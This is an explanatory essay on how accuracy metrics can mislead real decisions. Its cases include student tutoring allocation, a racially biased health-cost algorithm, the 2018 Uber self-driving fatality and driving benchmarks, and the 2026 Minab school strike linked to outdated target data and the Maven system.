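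Targeting by estimated benefit was clearly better than targeting by risk only in the Tennessee trial. The other trials had too little data, or too few relevant facts about each person, to predict who would benefit. When Sharma and Wilder simulated much better estimates by letting the model see part of the outcomes in advance, targeting by benefit produced significantly more total benefit in all five trials. A school with little data may therefore have to target by risk, but it should still be a reason to collect better data, since the lack of data doesn't show that risk is the right quantity to use. The school may not need precise estimates for every student. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (2026) finds that choosing a good group to treat can take less data than estimating how the effect varies from person to person.

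### Health costs in place of health needs

A model can also predict the wrong outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that US health systems used to choose patients for programs with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools covered roughly 200 million people a year. The software was supposed to identify patients with complex health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

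The score predicted health care costs accurately for both groups studied, 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because poverty and distrust of the health system can keep people from getting care. At the score that led to automatic enrollment, Black patients therefore had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients (4.8 compared with 3.8). Closing that gap in health would have raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

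An accuracy test based on costs could not have revealed the problem. The Society of Actuaries had used exactly such a test to compare ten widely used algorithms, including this one. To see how much the choice of outcome mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients and looked at the 3% with the highest scores in each:

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
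|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model scores best on the outcome it was trained to predict, so a buyer who compared all three on cost would choose the one that found the least illness. Doctors made the final decision for many patients, but they corrected only a small part of the bias. The manufacturer confirmed the finding on its own data from 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to test a model that predicted a combination of cost and health instead of cost alone. This reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score by 84%.

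A better measure of need does not solve the problem of students A and B. Obermeyer and colleagues note that finding the patients who would benefit most is a causal question, but health systems treat it as a prediction problem by assuming that the neediest patients benefit most. Predicting illnesses instead of costs measures need better, but it does not test that assumption.

### When a good prediction is enough

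Some decisions do not require an estimate of what the action would change. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella, which only requires knowing how likely rain is. It contrasts this with an official deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought, who needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

They express the difference in a formula. Let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both. The value of a little more of the action is

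dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀).

The first term is the direct value of the action. For an umbrella, this depends on whether it rains, so calculating it requires a prediction of Y. The second term is the value of any change the action makes to the outcome, which is zero for an umbrella because it does not affect the rain. A rain dance has a first term of zero because its only value would come from any rain it brings. Prediction alone is enough when the action does not change the predicted outcome and the decision-maker knows what the action is worth for each possible outcome.

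Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement for older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance program. Recovery is long and painful, so the operation does little for a patient who dies within the year. They predicted deaths between one and 12 months after surgery, leaving out the first month because the operation itself might cause those deaths. About 4% of all patients died in that period, compared with 24% of the riskiest tenth. Giving the riskiest patients' operations to eligible patients with a typical risk would avoid about 10,500 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for about 38,500 high-risk patients who would have survived, so someone still has to weigh the futile operations avoided against these delays.

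The patients most likely to die might also have been in the most pain and had the most to gain from surgery. The researchers checked this indirectly and found that visits for joint pain, physical therapy and joint injections did not vary significantly with the risk of death. Without a check like this, an accurate prediction of death would not have been enough to decide who should have surgery.

Tutoring is closer to the rain dance, because its purpose is to change whether the student graduates. Kleinberg and colleagues nevertheless list finding the highest-risk young people for help among their prediction problems. That works if the benefit rises with the risk, as it would for a vaccine that cuts everyone's risk by 90%. In the two-student example, it does not, because help removes about 2% of A's risk and 38% of B's. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of algorithms and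 judges, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues accept that prediction also needs a clear link to decisions, a full account of the payoffs, and unbiased estimates of what would have happened under a different decision.

### Better predictions or more places

Even where risk is the right quantity, a more accurate score may be worth less than room for more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two using the prediction-access ratio:

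PAR = (gain from a small increase in capacity) / (gain from a small increase in accuracy)

The gain is the increase in the share of at-risk people the program finds. Accuracy is R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. If the ratio is 2, an office should be willing to pay up to twice as much for one more point of capacity as for one more point of R².

They applied this to records of 274,515 German jobseekers, trying to find the roughly 15% of cases in which unemployment would last more than a year. Their model had an R² of only 0.15, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. Using the same model, an office that could screen 10% of jobseekers would find 28% of the long-term cases, and one that could screen 25% would find 56%. Finding three quarters would require screening about 40%. A simple decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper did only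 slightly worse than the complex model.

In one mathematical model, an extra point of capacity is worth at least as much as an extra point of R² whenever the predictions explain between 15% and 85% of the variation and the program has no more places than there are people at risk. Better prediction matters most when the existing predictions are almost useless or almost perfect. These results leave out costs, so improving accuracy may still be the better investment if it is much cheaper than hiring caseworkers. Success in the model is the number of at-risk people the program finds, not how much it helps them.

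In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) add the quality of the help, such as the size of cash payments to poor households in Ethiopia, to the improvements a planner can pay for. They conclude that no general rule identifies the best investment, because it depends on the program's current state, data and costs.

In the Wisconsin figures, the benefit of better predictions depends on how the help works. If help raises every listed student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, better predictions would add almost no graduates, while doubling the effect of the help would double the gain to about 715 graduates. If help instead enables one in eight of the listed students who would otherwise not graduate to do so, a perfect ranking would raise the gain from about 349 graduates to about 810.

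## Object detection and braking in self-driving cars

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing with its own self-driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sensors registered the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. Detecting her was a subtask of the deployed decision, which was whether and when to brake.

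### The crash in Tempe

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
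| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was moving sideways, towards the car's path. It could predict that someone would cross the road outside a crosswalk only if it continuously labelled them a pedestrian, and it never labelled her a pedestrian.

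The software planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that was no longer possible, and the car was about 22 metres from her. Uber had limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², increasing by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Stopping from 45 mph within those limits takes about 42 metres, so the car could not have stopped in time from 22 metres away. It could just have stopped if the software had correctly predicted her path 2.5 seconds before impact, when she was about 47 metres away.

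The software then waited for one second. Uber had built in this pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. The operator was supposed to take over during the pause, but no alert sounded until it ended. After the pause, the software would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even if braking harder would make the impact less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

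Police estimated that the car could decelerate at 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s². At that rate it would have needed about 21 metres to stop, so immediate full braking at 1.2 seconds might just have been enough, ignoring the time brakes take to respond. The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated how the car would have responded with this braking on, using 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

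The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone as the probable cause, not the software. It listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. The operator had looked down for five of the last six seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

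### How detection benchmarks count errors

A detection benchmark compares a system's output with objects that people have marked in recorded scenes. The detector draws boxes around objects and gives each a label and a confidence score. A box counts as correct if it has the right label and matches a marked object closely enough. According to *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026), the KITTI benchmark measures the match by overlap, and nuScenes, another driving dataset, measures it by distance.

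Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of marked objects that the detector finds. Accepting boxes with lower confidence raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision is precision averaged across all levels of recall, and mean average precision (mAP) averages this over the types of object.

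Suppose a test contains 100 cars and 100 pedestrians. One detector misses only a parked car behind the vehicle, and another misses only a person stepping into the road ahead. If neither reports anything that isn't there, each has an average precision of 0.99 for one type of object and 1 for the other. Both therefore have a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.995, even though only the second detector's miss is likely to cause a death.

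Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, point out that a false detection also lowers a detector's mAP by about the same amount whether the phantom object is directly ahead of the car or 30 metres behind it. mAP is calculated the same way whether the detector is used for driving, counting cars in a car park or military targeting. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) therefore proposes separating safe errors from unsafe ones, such as overestimating the distance to a vehicle that the car might hit.

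A score averaged over separate moments also hides how errors are spread over time. Suppose two detectors each watch a pedestrian for ten seconds, at ten images per second, and each labels 90% of the images correctly. The first detector mislabels the first ten images, while the second mislabels every tenth image. Software that discards an object's history whenever its label changes, like Uber's, would get nine seconds of continuous history from the first detector but at most 0.9 seconds from the second.

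### Measuring how an error changes the plan

Philion and colleagues proposed to judge a detector by its effect on a planner, the part of a driving system that chooses where the car will go. Their metric takes four steps:

1. Train a planner on recorded drives. Given a map and the objects seen in the last two seconds, it estimates how likely the car is to be at each point on a grid, in quarter-second steps over about four seconds.
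2. Run the planner on the objects that people marked in a scene. Call the resulting probabilities P.
3. Run the same planner on the objects that the detector reported in that scene. Call these probabilities Q.
4. Measure how far Q is from P at each time step, add up the results, and average them over all scenes.

The measure in the last step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)],

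where x runs over the possible positions. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. It becomes large if Q gives a low probability to positions that are likely under P.

Suppose a simplified planner chooses only between stopping and driving on. With a person ahead, it gives stopping a probability of 95%. If the detector misses the person, this falls to 5%, and the divergence is 0.95 × log(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.95), or about 2.65. With a parked car behind and a clear road ahead, the planner gives driving on a probability of 95%. If the detector misses the parked car, this might change to 94%, a divergence of about 0.001. By this measure, the missed person counts more than 2,000 times as much as the missed car.

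When Philion and colleagues removed nearby or fast vehicles from real scenes, their metric penalised this more than removing distant or slow ones, while the standard nuScenes score barely changed. They also showed online workers pairs of flawed detections that the two metrics ranked in opposite order, and asked which was more dangerous. The workers agreed with the new metric in 79% of 730 responses. Some of their comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task, and the study measured opinions about danger, not crashes.

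The metric's main weakness is that its results depend on the planner. If a planner were built on the assumption that nobody crosses away from a crosswalk, its plan would hardly change when the detector missed someone doing so, and the error would score as nearly harmless. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) recommends verifying the planner first and comparing only scores that come from the same planner. Philion and colleagues did not claim that their planner was perfect. The position it predicted as most likely was on average 1.27 metres from where the car actually went.

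The metric measures how much a plan changes, not how much harm the change does. A phantom obstacle that lowers the probability of driving on from 95% to 5% also scores 2.65, although stopping for nothing is usually less dangerous than hitting a person. A developer who wants the score to reflect that difference still has to decide how bad each kind of error is.

### Recorded drives and actual driving

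Another approach is to score the planned path. The easiest way is an open-loop test, which runs the system on recorded data and compares its plan with what the human driver did. The plan doesn't affect the recording, so even if the system plans to drive off the road, the next image is still from the middle of the lane. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what happens next, so if the car drifts, the system has to steer it back.

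Open-loop scores can be a poor guide to driving. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models to steer a simulated car and compared each model's average error in predicting an expert's steering with how often it reached its destination. In the usual set-up, with one forward-facing camera, the absolute correlation was only 0.39 among the half of the models with the smallest errors. Two models had similar average errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction.

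The correlation rose to 0.77 when the test data also included images from two cameras turned 30 degrees to the left and right. These images resemble what a car's camera records when the car is no longer pointing along the road, so models that could recover scored better on the test.

For several years, the nuScenes planning test was a standard way to compare driving systems. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a small model called AD-MLP that received the car's own motion but no camera images. Its average distance from the human driver's path was about 20% smaller than that of camera-based systems. The model also received the human driver's recent path, which might have given it an unfair advantage. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023)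 removed that input, leaving the car's speed, acceleration, heading and a navigation command. They compared this version with two leading camera-based systems, UniAD and VAD, and with a rule that continues straight ahead at the current speed.

| | Average distance from human path | Plans that hit an object | Plans that hit the road's edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
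| Own motion only | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |

The model without cameras did about as well as the others on the two usual measures but worse on the third, which Li and colleagues added. They found that 73.9% of the nuScenes data is driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually right. When they gave VAD blank images, it could no longer detect anything, but its plans got only slightly worse.

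AD-MLP cannot see its surroundings and, as expected, failed when it had to react to them. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 simulated routes, it completed no route without an infraction, according to results in *VECTOR-Drive* (2026). Open-loop tests can miss this weakness partly because of the scenes they use. *DriveE2E* (2025) ran an open-loop test on more varied driving, and AD-MLP had the largest error of the five systems tested, as well as the worst closed-loop results.

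### Simulated consequences

Recent tests differ in how much the car's actions affect what happens next. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, places the first version of the NAVSIM benchmark close to the open-loop end of this range and Bench2Drive at the closed-loop end. AlpaSim and similar simulators re-render real scenes from the car's current position, but on the AlpaSim track used in *Lao Siji* (2026), other road users only repeat their recorded movements.

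| Test | Images | Effect of the car's actions | Other road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes planning test | Recorded | None | As recorded |
| NAVSIM, version 1 | Recorded | The car follows one plan for four seconds, with no new images | As recorded |
| NAVSIM, version 2 | Recorded, then rendered in advance | The first plan determines which later views count most | Vehicles react by simple rules, pedestrians do not |
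| Bench2Drive | Computer graphics | The car's movements determine all later images | React |
| AlpaSim, challenge track | Real scenes, re-rendered | The car's movements determine all later images | As recorded |

The first version of NAVSIM shows that even a nearly open-loop test can improve by scoring consequences instead of distance from a human driver's path. Its score is

NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP)/12,

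where NC stands for avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping enough time before a possible collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. Because the formula multiplies by the first two terms, a comfortable ride cannot make up for a crash. This avoids the problem that Messick saw in ordinary total scores.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published scores with results on Bench2Drive. For seven systems, distance from the human path was only weakly related to driving performance (a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better driving). For eight systems with NAVSIM scores, the rank correlation between those scores and driving performance was 0.90. Both samples are small, and Bench2Drive scores can vary by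 about five points between runs of the same system.

SafeDrive had the best NAVSIM results for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping its distance, but came fifth of eight systems on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this ranking to Bench2Drive's penalties for slow driving. That explanation is doubtful, because they say the version of Bench2Drive used in this comparison scores slow driving separately. Two of the systems that ranked above SafeDrive on Bench2Drive had also made less progress than it did in NAVSIM.

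The second version of NAVSIM adds a test of recovery that doesn't require a full simulation (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025, *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*). The system first plans four seconds of driving from a real image. It then makes new plans from about a dozen images, rendered beforehand, that show the scene from places where the car might have ended up. The benchmark scores each new plan and gives more weight to those that start closer to where the first plan would have taken the car. The final score is the first plan's score multiplied by the weighted average of the new plans' scores.

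Cao and colleagues compared this method with a closed-loop simulator on 83 planners. The method's scores explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best open-loop method, and it needed 13 plans per scene instead of 80. However, all the planners received the true positions of surrounding objects, so the comparison could not show whether the method captures the effects of detection errors. Cao and colleagues also do not claim that its scores predict performance on real roads.

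One experiment compares perception with planning directly. A camera-based system received real images, then artificial versions of the same views, and then artificial views from positions away from the human driver's path. The perception score was the overlap between the system's map of its surroundings and the true map.

| Images | Perception score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 46.0 | 62.3 |
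| Artificial, same views | 37.6 | 61.0 |
| Artificial, shifted views | 36.9 | 44.2 |

Between the first two rows, the perception score got much worse but driving hardly changed. Driving got much worse only between the last two rows, where the perception score was nearly constant, so a team that watched only that score would have worried about the wrong images.

Full simulations also leave things out. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) notes that Bench2Drive's routes are only about 150 metres long, contain one dangerous situation each, and include towns that the systems have seen in training. The most direct recent evidence on whether simulators predict real driving comes from *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026). Six versions of the carmaker's driving model ranked in the same order in a closed-loop simulator as in tests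 with real vehicles, for both dangerous lane changes and late braking. The correlations had absolute values of 0.88 and 0.84. But with only six versions, the true correlations could plausibly be anywhere from slight to nearly perfect.

### Crash rates on public roads

Deployed fleets show how the whole system performs on the road, which simulators are meant to predict. Waymo reports that its taxis drove more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026).

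These figures are far better evidence of safety than any detection score because they reflect every step from the sensors to the brakes, as well as the behavior of other road users. But they apply only to the places where the cars drove. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reported that, in the institute's study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Waymo's cars also drive only on city roads that the company has mapped (Quartz, 2026).

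Deaths are so rare that even 270 million miles provides little evidence about a fleet's death rate. If human drivers on the same streets would cause one death per 100 million miles, an equally deadly fleet would still have about a 7% chance of covering 270 million miles without a death. Crash rates also don't show which component needs fixing, and a company can collect them only by putting its cars on the road.

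A dangerous flaw can stay hidden for a long time if the situation that triggers it is rare. Before the crash in Tempe, Uber's test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times. The company's records for the previous year and a half listed 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode across all its test sites. Another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of them, and none involved a test car hitting a pedestrian.

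## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible. US forces struck over 1,000 targets within a day of the war's start, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). They used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and suggests targets.

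Iranian officials said in March that the strike had killed at least 175 people. In April, Minab's prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 to 156, including 120 students, according to Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war. Airwars has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. The later counts are probably more accurate, because investigators needed DNA tests to identify many of the victims.

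The deployed decision was whether to fire at this building. Recognizing objects in images is one subtask of such decisions, and the only one with public accuracy figures. Most of what is known about the other steps comes from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon had not released its findings when O'Connor's article appeared on 26 November.

### A note outside the target database

The school building was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps Navy. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that a fence separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near it disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. A US official later told Congress that the school was on an active cruise missile base. Reason's *The U.S. Government's Shifting Excuses for Bombing a School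 in Iran* (2026) disputes this and describes the neighboring buildings as barracks, a clinic and a gym for sailors.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), which carries the Washington Post's reporting, explains how such a building can stay on a target list. The US Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of potential targets, each with a number and an agency responsible for updating its entry. For the school, that agency was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency or the intelligence staff of Central Command, the headquarters running the war. According to The New York Times, the entry still labeled the building as military when it reached Central Command, and officers there used the outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike.

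At least one analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, in a digital tool with no link to the target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The building came up for review several times, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

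Other news organizations reported much the same. CNN's sources said that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes and that analysts could not update all the entries before the war began, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Bloomberg published a longer investigation in September. Its sources also described analysts who saw the changes and a main database that never received them, according to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). This agreement makes the story more credible, but perhaps not by much, since the reporters may have spoken to some of the same officials.

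### Sixty percent accuracy

According to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites these figures in connection with Minab. The version of Maven used in 2026 may have been more accurate.

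This case is relevant because better recognition would not by itself have corrected a record that listed the building as military. Recognition software estimates what an image shows, but the decision to strike depended on what the building was being used for in February 2026, and Central Command took that information from a database. Sixty percent is not a high score, so the case does not show an excellent result misleading its users.

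According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, the compound was probably a fixed target that planners had selected long in advance, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Software that recognized every truck and radar in Iran could have left the school's entry unchanged. The analyst who noticed the school in 2019 identified it correctly, which would have earned full marks on a test like the detection benchmarks for self-driving cars, but the observation never reached the people choosing targets.

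Recognition software might still have prevented the strike if someone had used it to look for changes. Albergotti reports that the military has software that compares satellite photos pixel by pixel. But reviewers usually request a comparison only after they notice something odd, and a reviewer who trusted the old entry had little reason to request one. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab.

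A more relevant test would give the whole targeting staff, with their software, a set of old entries that included some buildings since converted to civilian use, and count how many of those buildings were still on the strike list at the end. Nobody appears to have published such a result for Maven. The software's own confidence ratings might not help much. Livingstone cites an experimental Air Force targeting system that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions in 2021 while rating its confidence at 90%. A general said the system had been trained on the wrong data.

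### Reviewers who read the same record

Before the US military strikes a target, staff normally nominate it, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Albergotti adds that reviewers would have looked over the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. An extra reviewer helps only if they can notice something the others missed.

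Suppose a list has 1,000 targets, and ten entries wrongly describe a civilian building as military. A reviewer who looks at current evidence misses one wrong entry in ten. If three reviewers do this independently, the expected number of wrong entries that all three miss is 10 × 0.1³, or 0.01. If all three see only the database, they miss all ten.

More generally, let c be the share of wrong entries for which every reviewer depends on the same outdated record. Let m be the share of the remaining wrong entries that each reviewer misses, and k the number of reviewers. The share of wrong entries that gets through is then

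c + (1 − c) × mᵏ.

With m at 10%, these are the numbers of wrong entries, out of ten, that remain on the list:

| Wrong entries for which all reviewers depend on the old record | One reviewer | Three reviewers | Ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.01 | Almost 0 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| All | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the middle row, going from three reviewers to ten barely reduces the number of remaining errors. Halving the share of entries that depend on the old record, from 20% to 10%, would halve it. For Minab, one person with a recent photograph or a search engine might have helped more than another reviewer's approval. The school had its own website, and Albergotti notes that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

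A legal review can have the same weakness. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, an analysis of the strike under the law of armed conflict, points out that a military lawyer who relied on the outdated classification would not have found the error. The usual estimate of civilian harm might also have missed it. Anyone who believed the building was a military facility would have expected few civilians inside, so the estimate could have been low and seemed to confirm that the strike was acceptable.

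People may also check less carefully when they think somebody else already has. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The New York Times reports that military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. For Minab, officers at Central Command were responsible for checking what they received from the Defense Intelligence Agency. When that agency's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with material from the agency that handles satellite imagery. In March, investigators were still trying to find out why this had not worked.

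US doctrine includes an optional check on the underlying intelligence, called target vetting. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure. The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence and a play area were already there, so the age of the imagery alone would not explain the mistake.

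### People, software or speed

Several current and former officials blame people and outdated data. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources said AI would be unlikely to make such a mistake, since software can search far more material than a human analyst. A former senior defense official quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer would have been surprised if the site had not already been on a target list, because the United States had planned for a possible war with Iran for decades.

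Later reports give AI a larger role. According to Chennamkulath, officials familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg about a chain of failures that included the old intelligence, the wrong classification, heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems and compressed timelines. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports a similar account, in which a system like Maven processed the outdated entry without enough human review. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check whether proposed targets are legitimate, and that mistakes will follow.

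Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. Reports also differ on Claude's general role. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times reports that it does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest.

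These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Maven may have worked as designed and still passed on a bad entry faster than anyone could check it. The embassy bombing shows that outdated data can cause such a disaster without modern AI, but speed may still have made a difference in Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer's sources said that older targets may not have been vetted again because of the speed and scale of the campaign, and that hundreds of locations were added to the list in the last weeks before the campaign. They did not know whether the school was one of those additions.

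The evidence that the record was wrong is much stronger than the evidence of over-reliance on AI. Many sources describe the record, and satellite images confirm that the building had changed. The claim of over-reliance rests on anonymous descriptions of an unpublished inquiry. To test it, outsiders would need to know whether Maven recommended this building, what it displayed about the age of the data, and how long reviewers spent on the target. Palantir's defense would look strong if reviewers had plenty of time and never opened the software's recommendation, and weaker if they had a few minutes and saw a high priority score but no date.

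### Facts a commander has to verify

The law of armed conflict asks about the present use of a building. Just Security sets out the main rules, which come from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the protocol, but these provisions are widely regarded as binding on all states. Under Article 52, an object is a lawful target only if two conditions hold:

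- Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action.
- Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

An attacker who is unsure about a building that normally serves civilians, such as a school, must presume that it is civilian. Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also take feasible precautions to limit harm, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

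A commander therefore needs to know what the building is used for now, what destroying it would achieve, and who is likely to be inside or nearby. An accuracy score for recognizing objects helps only indirectly with these questions. Correctly identifying a two-story building, or even a former barracks, would not have established that the military still used it.

How much checking is feasible depends on the time and staff available. If verifying a target takes an hour, 125 analysts could verify 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift. The New York Times reports that the two intelligence agencies involved have dozens or even hundreds of analysts posted to military commands. Spending an hour on each target would have been demanding but possible, especially for fixed sites that planners could check long before the war. Just Security finds it hard to reconcile a years-old record of a fixed site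 with the duty to do everything feasible, when public satellite images showed the site's conversion. Human Rights Watch (2026) likewise concludes that the US military clearly did not take all feasible precautions.

Breaking these rules is not automatically a war crime. International prosecutors would generally have to prove intent, which Just Security considers unlikely on the known facts. It considers a US court-martial for dereliction of duty more realistic, if investigators can trace the failure to a particular service member. Airwars quotes a surviving teacher who put the gap between the first two hits at less than a minute. If that is right, there was almost no time to reconsider after the first hit, and any useful check had to come before launch.

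### Changes since the strike

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by March the United States was assigning more analysts to vet targets as conditions on the ground changed. According to Livingstone, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo that month making Maven an official program, with adoption across the armed forces planned by September. The Pentagon announced an initiative on AI agents after the Los Angeles Times report. It does not appear to have announced a rule requiring someone to check old entries against current, independent evidence before a strike.

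The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to automatically compare the target list with public sources such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. Suppose this comparison caught nine of the ten wrong entries in the invented list above and falsely flagged 5% of the 990 correct ones. Analysts would have about 59 entries to examine instead of 1,000. The comparison would be useful because its errors come from a different source than the database's. It would still miss unmapped schools, and an enemy could learn to list military buildings as civilian ones.

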